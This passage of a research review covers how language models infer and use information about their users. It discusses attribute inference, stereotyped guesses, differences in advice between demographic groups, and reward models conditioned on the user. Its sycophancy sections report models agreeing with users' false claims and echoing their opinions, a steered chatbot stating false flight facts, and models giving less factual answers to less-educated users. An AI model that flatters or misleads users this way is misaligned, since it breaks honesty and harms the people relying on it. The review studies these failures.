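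A small model that does not use the 80% cue cannot get below 0.619. A larger one that uses it can approach 0.542, but adding more parameters cannot take it below that. This limit applies to cues that matter only because they suggest which group the user belongs to, but a message like "I'm reading this between meetings" suggests a short answer no matter who wrote it. Such direct cues may well be more useful than demographic ones, since the experiment with rater numbers by Orlikowski and colleagues found that lasting differences in people's ratings were mostly individual.

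### Reading personal attributes from text

The clearest evidence that larger models are better at inferring who wrote a text comes from *Beyond Memorization*. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. Llama 2 was right 51% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion, and GPT-4 reached 85.5%. The models could use subtle cues, as when GPT-4 worked out from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn" that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55% after a commercial tool had removed place names and other identifying details from the comments.

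These figures overstate what a model could learn about an average user. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and they scored only attributes that a human reader had inferred with reasonable certainty. People whose comments revealed nothing therefore didn't lower the models' scores.

A single conversation with a chatbot usually reveals much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a powerful recent model, to infer seven attributes of PRISM participants from one conversation at a time. Gender and English proficiency were the only attributes on which it clearly beat a baseline of always guessing the most common group. On education it scored 33 out of 100, compared with 60 for the baseline.

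A model can infer more about a user from months of conversation. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The first 5% of a history already contained most of the information about country and gender.

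Neither of these newer studies compared different sizes of the same model on this task. The evidence that size helps therefore still comes mostly from the Llama 2 comparison, which used public comments rather than requests to a chatbot.

### Does the model keep a picture of the user?

A model that can guess a user's age when asked may not take age into account when it answers other questions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for internal representations of user traits in Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on thousands of artificial conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. The probes identified the intended category in 94% to 98% of new conversations.

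The probes' high accuracy does not prove that the chatbot had inferred who the user was, because the wording of these conversations was enough to classify the users. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the same data using only short sequences of words and letters, without any language model, and they scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The artificial users also seem to have been easier to classify than real ones. When 19 people used the chatbot, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average after six turns.

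Changing the internal activity and watching the answers gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues shifted the activity towards one category or its opposite while the chatbot answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 matched the answers to the intended categories in 93% to 100% of cases. The chatbot's answers therefore depend on these directions, although a deliberate shift may be much larger than any that an ordinary message causes.

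Some of the changes affected factual claims as well as recommendations. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its activity towards low social class, it said there were no direct flights. A traveller with little money may prefer a cheaper connection, but that doesn't change which flights exist.

### When the guess is a stereotype

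Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how readily models draw conclusions about users from stereotypes. They wrote 14,000 scripted conversations for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In many, the simulated user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. After six questions about things associated with Asian people, a probe on Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral questions.

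Stating an identity did not always prevent a model from assuming a stereotyped one. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with a different gender, the probe on Llama 3.1 indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Users would have had trouble discovering such assumptions by asking. When users had not described themselves, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions about the user's identity.

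The same kind of error appeared in the real ChatGPT histories. The model studied by Zaman and Garimella tended to guess that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. It also identified about half of the Pakistani users and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

Average accuracy doesn't show how unevenly these errors are distributed. If the cue in the 70/30 example were right for 89% of the majority and 50% of the minority, total accuracy would again be 72%, but accuracy would fall from 68% to 50% for the minority and rise from 74% to 81% for the majority. Within each group, the people most likely to get the wrong answer are those whose messages resemble another group's, such as women who ask about Linux. If the message contains other cues, a larger model might notice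 them and correct the mistake.

### Different advice for different people

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues tested whether a model's guesses about a user's identity affect its advice. They added questions to the end of real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, with 50 questions each on salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics. Three models, with 8, 12 and 27 billion parameters, answered them.

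The differences between demographic groups were often statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 a year and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, at most two answers out of 50 differed. Significant differences were most frequent in the 27-billion-parameter model and least frequent in the 12-billion one, so there was no clear trend with size.

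Differences between individual conversations were far larger, up to $20,000 for salaries, and the topic of the conversation predicted them better than the user's identity. Discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while discussing a job search lowered it. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. A model can therefore treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to them.

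The model conditioned on a difference between inputs, as the optimist hoped it would, but the difference was irrelevant to what the user needed. The salary questions already described the job and the applicant's qualifications, so an earlier chat about holidays had little bearing on the right answer.

Other cues can have more serious effects. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, and discriminated against speakers of German dialects. A person with less schooling may want a simpler explanation that is just as accurate, but in another study the paper cites, models gave less factual answers when the conversation included a biography of someone with less education or weaker English.

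### Agreeing with the user

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to adopt a user's view even when that view is wrong or the user asked for an independent opinion. A recipe suggestion should reflect a user's dislike of spicy food because the best recipe differs between users, whereas the sum of 1 and 1 is the same for everyone. The test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) marks each user's claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can separate appropriate agreement from agreement with something that needs correcting.

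Training on human preferences can blur the distinction between what a user will approve of and what is true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people choose. A user's stated opinion therefore helps predict which answer that person will approve of, even when it is a poor guide to the truth. A reward model lowers its loss by learning this, so a larger one that infers more about users could also reward flattery more precisely.

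Early tests found more sycophancy in larger models. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that it increased with size in Anthropic's models, up to 52 billion parameters, and that training on human feedback did not reduce it. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues repeated three of the tests on Google's PaLM models. Simulated users described themselves and their views, then asked for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% between 62 billion and 540 billion. When the researchers removed the users' views, the models did not particularly favor the answers that would have matched those views.

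Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which option fits the user's opinion. If so, this is the ability the optimist was counting on. But it did not serve these users well, because they asked what the model thought and got their own opinion back.

The models also deferred to users on plain facts. Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected the sums nearly every time. When the user claimed to agree with a sum, models of every size tended to agree too.

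A short round of extra training reduced the problem. The researchers used examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion, and left out claims the model could not judge correctly by itself. Agreement with the user on the opinion questions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. The larger models also began rejecting almost all the false sums that the user endorsed, but the 8-billion-parameter model began to accept all of them. The researchers suspect it was too small to judge whether the claims were true.

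### Has the trend with size reversed?

On factual questions, larger models now tend to be less sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 openly available models on about 42,000 short questions with definite answers, adding a right or wrong suggestion from the user, worded in 21 ways. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often, although most of the improvement came between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters.

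Every model was still less accurate after a wrong suggestion. Average accuracy fell most, by 29 points to 28%, when the user presented the error as a shared belief, writing "we think" instead of "I think". Larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer.

Tests in other settings give mixed results. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell steeply with size (correlation −0.96) in small models that judge images of fantasy characters. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found no clear relationship in 13 models playing characters, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed models' behaviour. The largest model (70 billion parameters) was the least sensitive, but models with 7 billion to 14 billion varied widely, so training probably matters a good deal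 too.

Larger models may resist wrong suggestions because they know more, rather than because they give the user's opinion less weight. Yao, Parihar and colleagues point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that a model changes its answer only when the suggestion's influence exceeds the original answer's lead over the suggested one. A model that starts with a larger lead will therefore switch less often, even if the suggestion influences it just as much. The results of Seo and colleagues fit this explanation, because models that answered more questions correctly on their own also gave way to wrong suggestions less often.

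Yao and colleagues measured influence and lead separately in 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to claims from a professor than to those from an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected afterwards. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often after such an objection. Later training can therefore add this kind of sycophancy while increasing a model's confidence in its initial answers.

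None of this establishes that later training reversed the trend found by Perez and Wei. Their main tests asked for opinions, while Seo and colleagues asked about facts. The original trend also may not have been universal. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 repetition of one of the opinion tests, which found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI models without instruction training.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), the broadest recent test of personal choices, tested 106 models on 20 decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Both options in each decision were defensible, and the test asked about each in turn so that a model's own preference cancelled out. In five of six model families, the oldest versions agreed at least as often when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" as when asked the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", while the newest agreed less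 often with the first wording than with the neutral one. Claude models went from agreeing 7 points more often with the first wording to 39 points less often.

The apparent reversal depended on the wording. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Newer models had apparently become less likely to agree when users sought approval in one particular way, but a plain statement of the same preference still made them more likely to agree. Developers do not publish the sizes of many of these models, so Parikh could not separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

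## When the model is told who is asking, does size still matter?

A model that has to infer who is asking will sometimes be wrong, whatever its size. Developers can instead give the model information about the user, which reduces the lowest loss it can reach.

Telling the model who is asking removes the contradiction between the groups' answers, but the model still has to learn each group's answer and when to give it. These separate targets compete for capacity, so extra parameters can help.

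*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested conditioning with users who had opposite tastes. It used pairs of Reddit post summaries, labelled so that a majority of users preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. A pooled model predicted 58.9% of the choices correctly. The paper's method, which also receives information about the user, predicted 92.8%, although it was built on a language model with only about 350 million parameters. An earlier conditioned method with 6.3 billion more parameters reached 91%.

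A small model was therefore enough once it could tell the users apart. But when the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, PAL's accuracy fell to 79.5%. Conditioning on the user had removed the contradiction, but accuracy still depended on how much of the model could adapt. Real tastes may need more capacity, because these labels came from a rule and length is an unusually easy preference to learn.

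### Ways to supply the user's identity

Developers can describe a user to a model in several ways:

- **A learned vector** is a list of numbers for each user, which training adjusts along with the model's parameters. It requires training data from that person. In the summary experiment, P-DPO, the earlier conditioned method, was right about 91% of choices by users it had trained on but only 55% of choices by new ones.
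- **Weights on shared dimensions** describe each person as a mixture of a few preferences that the model has learned from everyone. A new user needs only a set of weights. PAL was right about 91.6% of new users' choices after seeing ten examples from each.
- **A written profile** describes the person in ordinary language, so the user can read it and correct mistakes. The user can write it, or a language model can infer it from the user's history.
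- **Past choices** can go straight into the prompt as examples. This leaves out nothing that a summary would lose, but the model has to work out for itself what the choices have in common.

Written profiles are more useful when they fit the situation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, point out that a person may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones at other times. Their system infers a new profile and a scoring guide for each question. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, this approach predicted 63.9% of choices on data from PRISM, compared with 58.5% for an earlier method that writes one fixed profile per user.

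People's choices may also reveal more about their preferences than their descriptions do. The PRISM participants wrote instructions for how a chatbot should behave. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that responses written with these instructions beat ordinary responses 61.9% of the time. Their method, PReF, won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons from a user and 80.2% after ten. However, language models simulating the participants supplied many of the comparisons and judged the results, so PReF may have learned some of the simulators' tendencies as well as the participants' preferences.

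### Shared dimensions and personal weights

PReF scores each response on several dimensions that all users share, then combines the scores with weights that belong to one user:

reward = λ₁ × φ₁ + λ₂ × φ₂ + … + λ_J × φ_J

Each φ is the response's score on one dimension, each λ is the user's weight for that dimension, and J is the number of dimensions. The difference between two responses' rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, as in an ordinary reward model.

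Training fits the scores and weights together to many people's comparisons. The researchers do not choose the dimensions in advance. In an experiment with simulated users, GPT-4 examined the responses at each end of the learned dimensions and gave the dimensions labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

Suppose training has produced two dimensions, detail and formality, and a new user called Ana arrives. PReF can estimate her weights as follows:

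1. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every response a 50% chance of being Ana's choice.
2. Ana compares two responses that differ by one point on detail and by nothing on formality. She picks the less detailed one. She then compares two that differ by one point on formality only, and picks the more formal one.
3. The method looks for the weights that make her choices most probable, with a penalty that keeps a few answers from producing extreme weights. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, the result is −0.40 for detail and +0.40 for formality.
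4. After five consistent answers on each dimension, the weights are −1.18 and +1.18.
5. Ana asks why the Roman Republic fell. The long answer scores 1.5 points higher than the short one on detail and 0.5 points higher on formality. For Ana, the difference in reward is −1.18 × 1.5 + 1.18 × 0.5 = −1.18, so she prefers the long answer with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.18), or about 24%.

Another user, Ben, also likes formal answers but picked the more detailed response every time. His weights are both +1.18, the difference in reward is +2.36, and the model gives a 91% chance that he prefers the long answer. One network serves both users, and each adds only two numbers to it.

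A larger network could score detail and formality more accurately, or find dimensions that a smaller one misses, but it cannot determine Ana's weights before she has revealed anything about them. With a larger network, the predicted chance that she prefers the long answer would still have been 40% after her first two answers.

Adding dimensions describes people more precisely but requires more answers from each of them. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from using more than six dimensions. They also tried asking each user about the pair of responses for which the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights mattered most, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

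PReF also worked with real people, although its dimensions came from simulated users. Twenty-eight volunteers each made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to estimate their weights on these dimensions. In 15 further comparisons, they preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Conflicting results on size

Enlarging models that already receive information about the user has had effects ranging from a large gain to a loss. VRF, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, uses weights on shared dimensions, like PReF, but also estimates how uncertain each user's preferences are. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a sample of someone's writing and tested whether the models could tell which of two texts matched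 its style. Ma and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model, including an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and VPL, which infers a hidden vector for each user.

| Task and method | Information about the user | Sizes (parameters) | Accuracy, smaller | Accuracy, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM choices, VRF | About 9 comparisons | 0.6 and 8 billion | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| PRISM choices, P-GenRM | Past choices | 8 and 70 billion | 65.3% | 66.2% |
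| Chatbot Arena choices, P-GenRM | Past choices | 8 and 70 billion | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| Personalized RewardBench, Bradley–Terry | Profile from past questions | 3 and 8 billion | 68.5% | 61.1% |
| Personalized RewardBench, VPL | Profile from past questions | 3 and 8 billion | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| News articles by the same author, untrained Llama 3.1 | One writing sample | 8 and 70 billion | 77.3% | 94.3% |

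The task explains much of the difference. In the writing test, the sample contains most of the evidence a model needs, and who wrote what is a matter of fact. A larger model does better because it compares texts more accurately. Giving the 70-billion-parameter model three samples instead of one raised its accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so it was not short of information.

Even there, a 7-billion-parameter model nearly caught up with a model ten times its size that lacked this training, after Li and colleagues trained the smaller one to reason about style. It matched news articles to their authors 93.8% of the time. The main test covered only five authors, so the figures could change a lot with others.

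PRISM choices contain less personal information for a larger model to use. A participant may have rated one reply higher because it was better by anyone's standards, because it suited that person, or for no lasting reason. In the VRF study, an ordinary reward model with 0.6 billion parameters and no information about the user was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 61.8% for VRF, which uses information about the user, at the same size. This gain of less than two points suggests that a larger model given the same information would have little more to learn about individual preferences.

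The 61.8% also shows that the training method can matter as much as size. For the size comparison, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in each model, which takes less compute. When they trained all the parameters of the smallest model, it did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter model had with only the added parameters trained.

The results for P-GenRM are similar. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier method at 70 billion by about one point on average. Scaling P-GenRM to 70 billion parameters added less than a point on either dataset, but having the smaller version evaluate each pair many times, partly from the viewpoint of similar users, added about three. On Chatbot Arena, an ordinary reward model without user information gained 3.9 points from the same increase in size. Size may help more when the model has less information about the user.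 However, the margins of error on that dataset are about two points, and the ordinary model gained only 0.2 points on PRISM.

The Personalized RewardBench results probably reflect training more than size. The smaller model belongs to a newer Llama generation than the larger one, and the researchers trained both on Chatbot Arena data before testing them on questions from elsewhere. A method that worked well on those questions at one size did not necessarily do so at the other.

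Adding the user's profile lowered the Bradley–Terry model's average accuracy from 70.4% to 68.5% at 3 billion parameters but raised it from 59.2% to 61.1% at 8 billion. Across all five methods, the profile helped the larger model in 12 of 15 comparisons. A larger model may make better use of a profile, or its weaker results without one may have left more room for improvement.

The amount of data from other people also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with networks of several sizes on PRISM, with added simulated choices. Larger networks did better, but the gap narrowed as the training data grew. The additional comparisons helped the model learn the shared dimensions but gave it no more information about each new user. A developer with many comparisons may therefore be able to use a small network, while one with few may gain more from a large one.

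Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested much smaller ranking networks in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They had a language model with 7 billion parameters write 64 responses to each prompt, then trained a ranking network to pick the one closest to what the user had written. They measured closeness with ROUGE-L, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1. Enlarging the ranking network from 1 million to 30 million parameters changed the score by at most 0.006 on any of nine datasets.

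The ranking network takes its input from the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter model, which has already processed the prompt, the profile and the response. Its results therefore don't show that a million parameters are enough to understand a user. When the researchers instead trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model to choose, it did better on all nine datasets, by an average of 0.019 on short texts and less than 0.01 on longer ones. The small network achieved 45% to 94% of the larger model's improvement, depending on the dataset.

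### Is information about users now the scarce resource?

These small gains suggest that better information about what each user wants would improve personalisation more than extra parameters would.

The largest effect of this kind comes from Personalized RewardBench. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, chose the right response at most 76% of the time without information about the user. When Ma and colleagues gave it the user's profile and the actual requirements behind the question, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. However, they had written one response to meet those requirements and the other to avoid them. The model could therefore apply a clear description of what someone wanted, but few real users supply one.

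In another test, P-GenRM judged responses only from the viewpoint of eight similar users, instead of using information about the user who was asking. Its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. These losses are several times larger than the gains from increasing the model's size to 70 billion parameters.

A short description of a person's values can preserve much of the information in their past ratings. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a rater's past ratings and describe the values behind them. A second model, with 9 billion parameters, then predicted the same person's other ratings from this description.

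They measured the usefulness of any information about a rater by how much it lowered the second model's loss. The share that a profile preserves is

(loss with no information − loss with the profile) / (loss with no information − loss with the past ratings)

Suppose the model's loss is 0.60 with no information about the rater, 0.50 with the rater's past ratings and 0.53 with only the profile. The profile then preserves 0.07 / 0.10, or 70%, of the improvement from past ratings. The best profiles preserved more than 70% on all four of the study's large datasets. Demographic details were usually much less useful, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor.

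The 70% is a share of what one model could extract from the available ratings, which is less than everything about a person. Model size also affected the extraction. Profiles written by models with 9 and 27 billion parameters improved predictions on three of the four datasets, while those written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a more capable model, improved them on all four. A larger model can therefore help turn a user's history into usable information, even if a smaller one then applies it.

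A model sometimes needs to know very little about a person. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. Two groups were enough to preserve 60% of the usable information in the DICES safety ratings and 51% in the political survey. Groups worked less well for judgments of hate speech and moral questions, where people's reasons varied more.

A method can also fail to use the information it has about a user. In the VRF study, on a dataset of simulated users with very diverse preferences, PReF was right 94.4% of the time about users with 45 known comparisons, but only 81.1% of the time about new users with nine. VRF's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 95.1%, so the nine comparisons contained most of the information the model needed, and PReF failed to extract it.

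Zhang and He (2026) found a similar problem in *Test-Time Personalization* when they trained a separate reward model for each person. On product reviews, the personal models' scores matched the true quality of responses slightly better on average than a pooled model's did. But for 25% of users, the personal model's scores were nearly constant and so almost useless for identifying the better response. The pooled model never failed this way. All the users had long histories, so the problem would probably be worse for ordinary users. A version of the personal models that also learned to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions largely avoided these failures, with the same data and a base model of the same size.

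More information also helps little when a person's choices contain little that is both personal and consistent. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal adjustments, even for people with more than 250 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used o3 as a judge on a sample from PRISM and gave it different kinds of information about the participants. It was 62.4% accurate with no such information, 63.3% with demographic details and 64.2% with the participant's own instructions. Adding an inferred profile and the participant's stated priorities to those instructions raised accuracy to 66.2%, which is still far from reliable.

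The hypothesis therefore holds for some tasks. When a capable model has to choose between two good answers, it often lacks information about what the user wants from that question, and extra parameters seldom make up for that. Recognising someone's writing style depends more on the model's ability. On ordinary preference data such as PRISM, neither size nor user information has yet helped much, and users' inconsistent choices may be part of the reason.

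### Conflicts that remain when the model knows the user

Some conflicts persist even if a model knows exactly what each person wants. This happens, for example, when several people share one output, such as a family's holiday plan or a team's meeting summary. As in the squared-error calculation, the best single output is a compromise that leaves an error for everyone who wanted something else. Knowing what each person wants can still help the model find a good compromise or present the choice clearly.

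People also have wishes about what a chatbot tells others. A parent may want it to refuse to give any teenager dieting advice, while a teenager wants that advice. A model conditioned on who is asking can give them different answers, which satisfies the teenager but not the parent. The reward models described here cannot represent the parent's objection, because they score a response only by the preferences of the person who receives it.

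Developers set some rules that apply to every user. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A user who wants something outside those boundaries will be disappointed however much information the model has about them. A larger model might apply the rules more accurately and refuse fewer harmless requests, but people who object to the rules themselves would still disagree with the developer.

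A model cannot always be told who is asking, because some people are new, share an account or do not want a company to keep a record of their preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest giving a new user the average of the known users' preferences, which gives that person the same compromise as the pooled model. In the 70/30 example, the loss floor was 0.619 for a pooled model and 0.378 for one given the user's group. If a quarter of each group stayed anonymous, the floor would be 0.25 × 0.619 + 0.75 × 0.378 = 0.438. Anonymous members of the minority would bear most of the harm, because they would again get the majority's answer.

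Sorensen and colleagues suggest group profiles to reduce privacy concerns, because the system then stores which broad description fits a person instead of a detailed individual profile. A chatbot can also ask about the preference that matters for the current question, such as whether the user wants a short answer, without learning anything else about them.
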